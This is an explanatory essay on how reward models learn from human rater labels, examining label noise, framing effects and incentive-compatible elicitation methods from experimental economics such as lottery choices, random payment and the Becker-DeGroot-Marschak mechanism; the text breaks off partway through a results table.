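# Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Human Preferences for Reward Modelling, and Framing Effects in Rater Labels

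## What does a reward model learn from its raters, and what is an honest label?

Reward modelling is a way of training AI systems on human judgement. Developers pay people, called raters, to compare or score a model's outputs, and each recorded judgement is a label. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels, and use its predictions as the score that the first model learns to maximise. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it for qualities that no program can easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable.

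The procedure assumes that a label reflects what the rater prefers. Experimental economists have studied a similar assumption for some sixty years. To learn what people would pay for something or how much risk they would bear, they are wary of simply asking, so they design incentive-compatible procedures, in which a person does best by answering truthfully. Psychologists have documented framing effects, which are changes in an answer caused by presentation alone. Both literatures are relevant to a rater choosing between two chatbot responses.

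### From the rater's screen to a score

Researchers had trained software on human rankings before, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to video games and simulated robots. Raters watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, typically within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

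One of the best-documented cases for language models is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine candidate responses. Software then split the ranking into pairs, giving 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Each pair consisted of the prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. To save money, the team had only one rater label most comparisons.

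Other developers show raters two responses and ask them to mark their preference on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so forces raters to choose. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" both become "A beat B".

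To turn such verdicts into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for response A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

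Training runs the formula backwards. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out one number instead of text. For each pair it computes two scores, and the training algorithm imposes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the gap stands at 1 in favour of A. A label for A then costs 0.31 and nudges the gap up; a label for B costs 1.31 and pushes the gap down almost three times as hard. If raters pick A 73% of the time, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. If they pick A 80% of the time, it settles near 1.39. (With one label per pair, no single pair supplies such a percentage. The reward model pools pairs that resemble one another.)

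So a reward gap records how often raters choose one kind of response over another, regardless of why. If showing A first raised its share from 73% to 80%, the gap would grow from 1 to 1.39, as if A had become a better response.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the Bradley-Terry model as a tractable way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise. It does not claim that human values are literally single numbers. Only differences between scores carry information, because adding the same constant to every response's score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

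The formula also needs to account for human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap in reward, which caps any response's predicted share at 95%. This assumption accounts for random slips but not for errors that lean in one direction.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This is different from the 73% above, because two people who each pick A with probability 0.73 agree only 61% of the time. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a gap of about 1.6, assuming that every pair has the same gap and that raters differ only by chance.

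Once trained, the reward model takes the raters' place. It scores the language model's responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The language model can therefore be rewarded for reproducing any pattern in the labels, whether or not the designers wanted it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, warns that testing a model with the same pool of raters who trained it shows that the model fits those raters, but not whether their judgements capture what the designers care about.

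Developers now take labels from other AI models and from programs that verify answers, as well as from human raters. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human judgements still matter for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### Utility and incentive compatibility

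In economics, a utility is a number assigned to each outcome such that a person prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility as the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a sunny day at the beach has utility 10 for someone, a day at home 4 and a rained-out beach trip 0. If the chance of rain is 50%, the beach has an expected utility of 5, so this person goes.

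A ranking alone could not have settled that, because ordinal data only place the sunny beach above home and home above the wet beach. Cardinal data also give the distances between these outcomes, which determine the decision.

Labels are ordinal, meaning they record which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. The size of the gap between two responses' rewards reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, which need not match how much they care. For example, nearly all raters will pick a response without a typo over the same response with one, even though few care much about the difference. This is one reason some researchers argue that ordinal labels are not enough.

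In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two options. The comparisons never run in a circle. No outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could offset it. And mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change the preference between them. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, argues that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a single score, but that labels satisfy essentially none of its conditions because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles and cover many qualities at once.

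That claim is too sweeping to apply to all labels. Where one response is clearly better, raters plausibly do have stable preferences, and even Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticise current practice, accept this. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores does not require the theorem either, because a rater who compares two responses faces no gamble. The theorem becomes relevant in the next step, reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score over the responses a model might give. Averaging makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful.

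Incentive compatibility concerns the answer a person gives, whatever the preference behind it. A procedure is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, a person does best by answering truthfully. According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), researchers who run experiments on beliefs usually offer payments that make the truthful report uniquely optimal. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a paper on paying crowds for measurements and opinions, covers the case where one person's pay depends on other people's reports. It requires truth-telling to be a strict equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else reports truthfully, anyone who doesn't must expect to earn less.

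The words "uniquely" and "strict" matter because a rater paid a flat fee per label earns the same for an honest label as for a coin flip. The rater gains nothing by lying, but also has no financial incentive to make the effort of reading two long responses.

The stated assumptions may also be false for real people, because they misunderstand or distrust payment rules. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) therefore ask not only for a proof but also for behavioural incentive compatibility, which means that real people answer truthfully under the procedure's incentives.

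### Three ways a label can fail

The simplest failure is low effort, as when a tired or hurried rater clicks without reading. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, one rater gave both 47 and 1 to the same useless reply, which merely repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the 47 came from careless reading. If careless labels are random, the damage is fairly mild. When a fifth of all labels are random, a true preference share of 73% for the better response appears as 68%, and the learned reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78, but the better response still scores higher.

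Deliberate misreporting is different, because the rater has read the responses and formed a view but recorded another one. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford course text on learning from human preferences, warns of raters who label strategically because they expect certain patterns to bring them better outcomes. The outcome might be a bonus, continued work, or a finished model that leans the way the rater wants. These errors can all point in one direction, in which case collecting more labels does not average them out.

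A careful, sincere label can also depend on presentation. The rater reads both responses and reports an honest view, but that view would have been different if the other response had come first or the question had been worded differently. Psychologists call preferences "constructed" when people form them while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Labels for model outputs do shift with wording and order. In the extreme case, the rater has no preference to report. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

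Ghafouri and colleagues call that a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to measurement failures and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. Because all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The researchers also relied on the content of the exchange to classify the cases. They counted an unstable score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives raters nothing to have a preference about, but a rater who had an opinion and was bored would produce the same scores.

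Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items. This is decent evidence that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistencies and that some may reflect sincere instability. It isn't decisive, because a rater can pay attention during the checks but not on other items.

Payment can directly address low effort and misreporting by making careful reading worthwhile and false reports unprofitable. Its effect on sincere answers is less clear. A rater whose view has already shifted with the order of the responses sincerely holds that view, so a bonus for truthful reporting gives them no reason to answer differently. Higher stakes might make raters think harder and rely less on such cues, but only experiments can settle whether they do.

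### Honest about what?

A rater's honest answer depends on the job the rater was hired to do, whereas the discussion so far assumes that each rater has one true answer to give. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three such jobs. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under the evidence model, raters supply independent evidence about some fact, which may be a fact about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

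Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take twice the maximum dose of paracetamol for a bad headache. Response A is blunt and correct, "No. That much can destroy your liver." Response B offers sympathy, suggests staying near the recommended dose and mentions that a pharmacist can help, but leaves the danger vague. The rater believes that people should be told about medical risks directly.

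If the rater's job is extension, and the designers have told raters to put warmth first and treat brusqueness as a fault, the honest label is B. A rater who picks A out of conviction has answered a different question. If the job is to give evidence on which response describes the danger more accurately, the honest label is A, even from a rater who found that response rude. If the question is which response most users would rather receive, the same rater may honestly answer B while personally preferring A. Under the authority model, the rater's own considered view determines the honest label, so it is A for this rater and may be B for another without either being mistaken.

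The choice of model also settles whom to hire and how to check their work. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| The rater's job | Whom to choose | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' own answers; agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | A single verdict is often defensible |
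| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of its views | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | Keep the share on each side |
| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative group | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

Authority is the most demanding of these, because it requires a representative group and designers who have agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne concedes that a lone contractor does not have this authority.

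Labelling projects rarely tell raters which job they have. Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, and the paper supports this reading. Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers", and they chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. Yet the instructions asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose understanding of those words to use. Raters were also told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could therefore have honestly given the same pair of responses opposite labels at the two stages. Lambert's lecture lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

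Coyne proposes splitting the task because the question "which response is better?" combines matters of evidence, such as whether a dosage is correct, with tone, which is mostly for the designers to decide. Labelling each quality separately would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much more accuracy should count than warmth.

The rater's job also determines whether a payment rule rewards honest labelling. A bonus for matching the designers' answers supports honest labelling under the extension model. Under the authority model, the same bonus would pay the rater in the paracetamol case to misreport by picking B.

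## How do choices between lotteries measure risk attitudes and strength of preference?

Reinforcement learning needs the distances between the scores of responses, which a ranking doesn't provide. Economists estimate such distances with lotteries, which are options that yield stated outcomes with stated probabilities. They look at how much risk of a bad outcome a person will accept for a chance at a good one, which shows how far apart the outcomes are for that person.

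### From a ranking to a scale

The method rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires that a person can compare any two options, that their preferences never run in a circle, and that those preferences satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if someone ranks three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to them as the middle one.

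*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first pays an apple on heads, the second pays a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in what they pay on heads.

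If someone meets all four conditions, their choices between lotteries determine the utility of every outcome once an arbitrary zero and unit are chosen. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero and unit, so the step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C on both scales.

Researchers can therefore compare strengths of preference by asking people to choose between lotteries. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone prefers A to B by as much as they prefer C to D. In utilities, that means u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which rearranges to u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides gives the average utilities of two lotteries, one with an even chance of A or D and the other with an even chance of B or C. So, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the two gaps are equal exactly when the person is indifferent between these lotteries.

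### The standard gamble on three responses

Suppose a user pastes a rental contract into a chatbot and asks how much notice they must give before moving out. The best of three responses states the correct period and quotes the clause. The middle one also gives it correctly but buries it in four paragraphs of general advice, and the worst gets it wrong.

The procedure economists call the standard gamble places the middle response on a scale where the best response has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The rater chooses between the middle response for certain and a lottery that yields the best response with probability p and otherwise the worst. The experimenter varies p until the rater is indifferent. The lottery's average utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the middle response has utility p. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*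 that proofs of the theorem build the utility function in the same way.

A rater who breaks even at p = 0.9 will accept at most a 10% risk of a wrong answer to avoid the padding. A rater who breaks even at p = 0.2 dislikes padding almost as much as a wrong answer. Both rank the three responses in the same order, so if neither makes mistakes, their labels will match on every pair.

They would still want different chatbots. Suppose one chatbot always gives the middle response, and another gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time. The second has an average utility of 0.6 for both raters. The first has a utility of 0.9 for one rater and 0.2 for the other, so they disagree about which chatbot is better, but their labels don't show this.

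The value of p depends on the endpoints. If the worst response were dangerous instead of just wrong, p for the middle response would move closer to 1, even though that response hadn't changed. The procedure also doesn't make one rater's units comparable with another's, because the researcher chose the endpoints of each scale.

James (2011), in *Incentive compatible elicitation procedures*, devised a way to reward participants for the thought it takes to state a break-even probability honestly. The method is related to the random-price mechanism. For example, a participant holds $1 and hears about a lottery that pays $2 or nothing. They state the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap the dollar for the lottery. A computer then draws a chance at random. If the draw is higher than the stated figure, the participant swaps the dollar for a lottery with the drawn chance of winning.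 Otherwise they keep the dollar.

Suppose a participant's true break-even point is 60%. If they claim 80%, the outcome changes only when the draw falls between 60% and 80%, and they then miss a lottery they would have preferred. If they claim 40%, the outcome changes only when the draw falls between 40% and 60%, and they then get a lottery they like less than the dollar. A false answer therefore never helps them and can leave them worse off.

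James checked whether people understood this by including rounds in which the right answer didn't depend on their taste for risk, such as when the cash equalled one of the lottery's two prizes. Among 28 economics students, the share of answers within one percentage point of the correct one rose from 50% in the early rounds to 96% in the late ones. In a reversed version, where another 28 students could earn a premium by taking on the cost of a lottery's payout, the share rose only from 68% to 75%. The procedure provably rewards honesty, and the instructions had told everyone so and shown why, but accuracy still depended on practice and on which version the students used.

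### Ten choices between a safe and a risky option

When the outcomes are sums of money, choices between lotteries measure attitudes to risk. A lottery with an even chance of paying $3.85 or $0.10 pays about $1.98 on average. Someone whose utility is the square root of the money would be just as happy with $1.30 for certain, so $1.30 is their certainty equivalent for the lottery. They are risk-averse because their certainty equivalent is below the average payout. A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent would equal the average, and a risk-loving person's would be higher.

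Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, turned this idea into a list of ten choices. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both options have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and this chance rises down the list.

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
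| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | $1.17 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | $0.83 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | −$0.85 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | −$1.18 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | −$1.52 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | −$1.85 |

In row 1, only an extreme risk-seeker would pick B. A's advantage in average winnings shrinks to 16 cents by row 4. B has the higher average from row 5 onward, and in row 10 the choice is between a certain $3.85 and a certain $2.00. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average, so they choose the safer option, A, in the first four rows and then switch to B. Risk-averse people stay with A for longer, giving up some average winnings to avoid the risk of getting only 10 cents.

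Holt and Laury converted a switching point into a number using the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), where x is the payoff and r measures risk aversion. Utility is proportional to money when r is 0 and to its square root when r is 0.5. If r is 0.5 and we ignore the constant divisor, A has an average utility of 1.35 in row 6 and B has 1.30, so the person still plays safe. In row 7 the figures are 1.37 and 1.47, so the person switches to B after six safe choices. Repeating the calculation with other values of r gives a range of 0.41 to 0.68 for someone who makes six safe choices.

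Holt and Laury gave the list to 212 people, mostly students along with some business school faculty. Everyone first made the choices for real money at the stakes above. Most then made them again with every prize multiplied by 20, hypothetically, for real money, or both in turn.

| Safe choices | Implied r | Original stakes, paid | 20 times, hypothetical | 20 times, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
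| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | Above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Two thirds of participants were risk-averse even when every prize was under $4. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.2 to 6.0 when the money was real, but made no significant difference when it was hypothetical. Small groups totalling 18 people also faced prizes 90 times the original, with the riskier lottery, B, paying $346.50 or $9. They made 5.3 safe choices on average when the money was hypothetical and 7.2 when it was real. Six of the 18 refused B until there was no chance of getting the $9.

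In Holt and Laury's experiment, 93 participants made both hypothetical and real-money choices at 20 times the baseline stakes. With real money, 44 were more cautious and only 7 were less cautious. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended hypothetical questions on the grounds that people often know how they would behave in a real choice, but the participants who erred here mostly underestimated their own caution.

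The order of the tasks complicates this comparison. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: Comment*, objected that the high paid stakes always came after other lists, and found that doing a low-stakes list first magnifies the effect of raising the stakes. Holt and Laury accepted the criticism. The 2002 figures therefore probably overstate the effect of large real stakes. Order probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because participants finished with the original low-stakes list and returned to an average of about 5.3 safe choices, which wouldn't have happened if they had simply grown more cautious with experience.

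No single r describes these people either, because with this utility function, multiplying all prizes by 20 should leave every choice unchanged. A function in which aversion to a gamble of fixed dollar size stays constant fits the low-stakes choices but predicts nine safe choices at 20 times the stakes, far above the observed six. Holt and Laury fitted a hybrid of the two functions and estimated that relative risk aversion, which r measures, is about 0.3 for a payoff of $2 and about 1.2 for a payoff of $180. A switching point therefore measures caution at one level of stakes, and other procedures can give a different measure of the same person's attitude to risk.

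### Paying for one decision out of many

Holt and Laury's participants made ten choices per list but received money for only one, picked at random afterwards. If every choice is paid, people choose the combination they want rather than judging each choice separately. Healy, an economist at Ohio State University, illustrates this in lecture slides with a choice between a left shoe and an apple, followed by a choice between a right shoe and a banana. Someone who prefers either fruit to a single shoe may still take both shoes. In a financial example from an Ohio State University overview, a risk-averse person picks a stock over a treasury bill every time because a collection of stocks may carry little risk.

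Paying for one randomly drawn decision gives the participant a single item rather than a bundle. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, proved that this is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay for several decisions if people satisfy statewise monotonicity. This condition requires a person to prefer one complete set of answers to another if it gives them something at least as good whichever decision is drawn, and something better for at least one decision.

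To see why this produces honest answers, suppose someone prefers to switch to B in row 7 of the list but says they switch in row 9. The lie matters only if the draw selects row 7 or row 8, and in both cases the person gets the option they like less. However, people who treat the draw and the lotteries as one large gamble, and judge only the overall odds, satisfy the condition only if their preferences also satisfy independence, and many people's don't.

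Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, tested the condition with a list of 20 choices between a lottery with even chances of $10 and $5 and a lottery whose chance of paying $15 rose with each row. Some students knew they would be paid for row 14, where the chance of $15 was 70%, while others knew they would be paid for a random row. Both groups saw the same list, so Brown and Healy could attribute a difference in row 14 to the payment rule. In that row, 70% of those paid for row 14 chose the $15 lottery, compared with 52% of those paid for a random row. When new participants saw the choices on separate screens in random order, the figures were 56% and 59%, no longer a significant difference.

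Brown and Healy conjecture that a list leads people to merge the decisions into one, though they have no direct evidence of it. They conclude that separate screens restore honest answers. The evidence for this is thin, because each group had only about 60 people and the first result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The conclusion depends on the contrast between the two formats, which has a p-value of roughly 0.08 when computed from the published percentages. Participants were also less consistent with separate screens. A third took the risky option in one row and refused it in a row with better odds, compared with 5% in the list format. Brown and Healy regard these reversals as real features of people's preferences that the list had hidden.

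Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, report less reassuring results from a much larger online experiment. The 1,003 participants each made 24 choices on separate screens, knowing that one might be drawn for payment. They then made one further choice, which repeated one of four tasks from earlier in the experiment. Half of them learned beforehand that this choice alone would determine their bonus.

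Random payment did not detectably change choices between $5 for certain and an 80% chance of $7, or choices in a version of that task set within a larger lottery. It did distort choices between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7: 56% of people picked the safer option under random payment, compared with 75% when the choice was sure to count. In the fourth task, people said which of two grids had more black dots, earning $6 for a correct answer and $1 for a wrong one. On comparable grids, 61% answered correctly under random payment, compared with 84% when the answer was sure to count.

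Nobody prefers a wrong answer when counting dots, so the last difference must reflect effort. Median time on the task was 20 seconds under random payment and 57 seconds in the final part. In the first part, each decision had a 1 in 48 chance of determining payment, so a correct answer was worth about 10 cents on average, compared with $5 for people who knew that the final choice would count. Comparing two long chatbot responses is more like counting dots than choosing a gamble, because the rater has to work to find out which option is better. Paying for only one label in many may therefore give raters little incentive to read the responses, even if it removes any incentive to lie.

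### Payment in lottery tickets

Risk aversion can distort measurements of other things, such as beliefs, because risk-averse people tend to choose answers with safer payoffs. One remedy is to pay participants in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Instead of earning 40 cents, a participant earns 40 tickets out of 100, which gives them a 40% chance of winning, say, $50.

The reasoning follows from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If the $50 has a utility of 1 and no prize has a utility of 0, then 40 tickets have a utility of 0.4 and 80 tickets have twice that, however quickly the person's utility for money flattens out. An even chance of 80 tickets or none therefore has the same utility as 40 tickets for certain. In theory, everyone should be risk-neutral about tickets, including people who are very cautious about cash.

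This depends on people treating probabilities strictly in proportion, as independence implies. Two of the choices that Calford and Chakraborty studied were between a certain $5 and an 80% chance of $7, and between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so independence requires the same preference in both. Only 59% of participants were consistent under random payment. After correcting for the distortion caused by the payment rule, Calford and Chakraborty put the figure at 69%. Some of the remaining 31% will have made mistakes, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

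Direct tests have produced conflicting results. Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink reported in 1999 that people paid in tickets deviated further from risk neutrality than people paid in money. In 2013 Glenn Harrison, Jimmy Martínez-Correa and Todd Swarthout reduced the procedure to very simple choices and found that tickets moved people towards risk neutrality. Tickets may reduce the influence of risk aversion, but a researcher can't assume that they have removed it.

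### What lotteries add to reward learning

Machine learning researchers have worked out what different kinds of judgement can reveal about a reward function. They usually speak of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as a robot's path through a room or a chatbot's complete response.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example of information that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. An agent can play safe and receive 0, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages +0.5 and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a rater who makes no mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so no number of outcome comparisons can determine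 whether the agent should gamble.

A standard gamble would measure how much a person values a win relative to a loss by finding the probability of winning at which they are indifferent between taking the bet and declining it. Suppose that, compared with declining, losing lowers their utility by 10. If winning raises it by 11, the break-even probability is 10/21, or about 48%, so they would accept a 50% chance of winning. If winning raises it by 9, the break-even probability is 10/19, or about 53%, so they would decline.

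Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general result, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to the choice of zero and unit. This is enough to determine the best behaviour in the same environment. Error-free comparisons of single trajectories may reveal only the order of their rewards, which can be insufficient to determine the best behaviour when outcomes are uncertain.

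But human labels contain errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters make more mistakes when two rewards are close, so the gap between the rewards can be estimated from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, these noisy comparisons determine even the unit of reward, which choices between lotteries do not. Reward modelling already uses this to convert a 73% majority into a reward gap of 1.

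However, the distances depend on the assumed pattern of errors, and many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information. Lottery questions measure strength of preference more directly. For a typo that nearly all raters notice but few mind, raters can be asked what risk of a much worse response they would accept to avoid it. This method also relies on assumptions, in this case about how people handle probabilities.

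For long tasks, developers may want a reward for each step as well as a total. The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions suffice for scoring whole trajectories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if people judge policies by the trajectories those policies produce, and the number of possible trajectories is finite, trajectory scores can reproduce any ordering of policies that satisfies continuity and independence. To split the total into step rewards, Bowling and colleagues add the condition that putting the same first step in front of two histories must scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

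Raters might also supply the missing information without seeing a lottery. Knox and colleagues propose treating labels as judgements of decisions instead of outcomes, so that buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even when the ticket wins. In their example, a rater who judges this way approves of the gamble when a win is worth 11, whether or not it wins, and disapproves when a win is worth 9. This model predicted people's labels in a simple delivery game better than the usual model did. It depends on raters recognising good decisions, which they are less likely to do in fields they don't know well.

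No published study seems to have asked raters of model outputs to choose between lotteries. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which argues for collecting cardinal feedback, lists ratings inferred from lottery choices as future work. It would be easy to ask the rental question hypothetically, but harder to give raters an incentive to answer honestly. They would have to receive whichever response the lottery produced, and none of the three would be useful to a rater who isn't moving house.

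## How do random prices and scoring rules reward honesty, and do people respond as predicted?

Lottery choices narrow down a person's break-even point one question at a time. Economists often prefer to ask for a number directly, such as the most someone would pay for a mug (their willingness to pay) or how likely they think rain is. But people may misreport these numbers. For example, buyers may name low prices in the hope of a bargain, and sellers may name high ones. The random-price mechanism removes the incentive to misreport values, and the binarized scoring rule removes it for beliefs. For each method, a short proof shows that telling the truth is the best strategy. Yet in experiments where the researchers know the right answer, many people still give a different one.

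### A price the buyer cannot influence

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the random-price mechanism in 1964, and economists often call it BDM after their initials. In the buying version, a participant states the highest price they would pay for the mug, and a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the participant buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep their money. The stated price affects whether they buy but not what they pay.

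Participants do best by stating their true value, for the same reason as with James's break-even probabilities. Suppose the mug is worth v to a participant, but they state a different figure, b.

A false figure b changes the outcome only when the drawn price lands between b and v. If b is above v, the participant then pays more for the mug than it is worth to them. If b is below v, they miss a mug they could have bought for less than it is worth to them. A false figure therefore never leaves the participant better off, and at some prices it leaves them worse off.

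This argument doesn't depend on the participant's attitude to risk, because stating the true value does at least as well as any other answer, whatever price is drawn. It assumes that v stays fixed while the participant answers and that the participant understands the rule. The same argument applies to the selling version, in which an owner states the lowest price they would accept and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

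### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the mug is worth $6 and the computer draws a price between $0 and $10, with every price equally likely. A truthful participant buys 60% of the time, at an average price of $3, and so gains $1.80 on average. If they say $7 instead, the result changes only when the price lands between $6 and $7. That happens 10% of the time and makes them overpay by 50 cents on average, so overstating the value by a dollar costs an average of 5 cents per draw.

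In general, when prices are uniform over a range R, an error of d changes the result with probability d/R and then costs d/2 on average. The expected cost is

d/R × d/2 = d² / (2R)

On the $10 range, an error of 50 cents costs just over 1 cent, and an error of $2 costs 20 cents. Small errors cost little because they affect only trades that the participant hardly cares about. A narrower range makes errors more expensive. If prices ran from $4 to $8, a $1 error would cost 12.5 cents. But to choose that range, the researcher would need to know roughly what the mug was worth to the participant before asking.

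Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, trace this concern to Glenn Harrison, who pointed out in 1989 that bids in laboratory auctions could look far from optimal but cost the bidders almost nothing. A bidder who doesn't think hard about losing 5 cents isn't necessarily irrational.

### A card worth exactly $2

Only the owner of a mug knows what it is worth to them, so nobody else can tell whether their stated price is honest. In an experiment published in 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott avoided this problem by giving participants a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2. They then used the random-price mechanism to ask for the lowest price at which each participant would sell the card back. The right answer was $2 for everyone, but without training, only 16.7% of participants came within 5 cents of it.

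Cason and Plott argued that many participants had mistaken the procedure for an ordinary sale, in which sellers receive the price they ask. A seller who believes this has good reason to ask for more than $2. If prices ran from $0 to $6, for example, the best price to ask would be $4, which gives a one in three chance of a $2 profit. This explanation cast doubt on the mechanism and also on some results that psychologists had attributed to framing, which might simply reflect confusion about the rules.

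Others disputed how much misunderstanding of the rules can explain. People typically demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and in 2015 Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber argued that this gap can arise even when people understand the rules. Drichoutis and colleagues also doubt that misunderstanding explains their own results, which come from a much larger version of the card experiment.

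They recruited 2,575 people online and gave each of them six selling tasks. The card was worth $1 or $3, and the highest possible price was $4, $5 or $6. The instructions included worked examples and a quiz that corrected wrong answers, and the researchers excluded people who rushed through the screens or failed both attention checks. Even so, only 15.5% of the asking prices were exactly right, and 31% were within a tenth of the card's value. Their regressions imply the following average errors for people who were certain to be paid for one task out of the six:

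| Highest possible price | Average error, $1 card | Average error, $3 card |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 48 cents too high | 29 cents too low |
| $5 | 67 cents too high | 8 cents too low |
| $6 | 90 cents too high | 17 cents too high |

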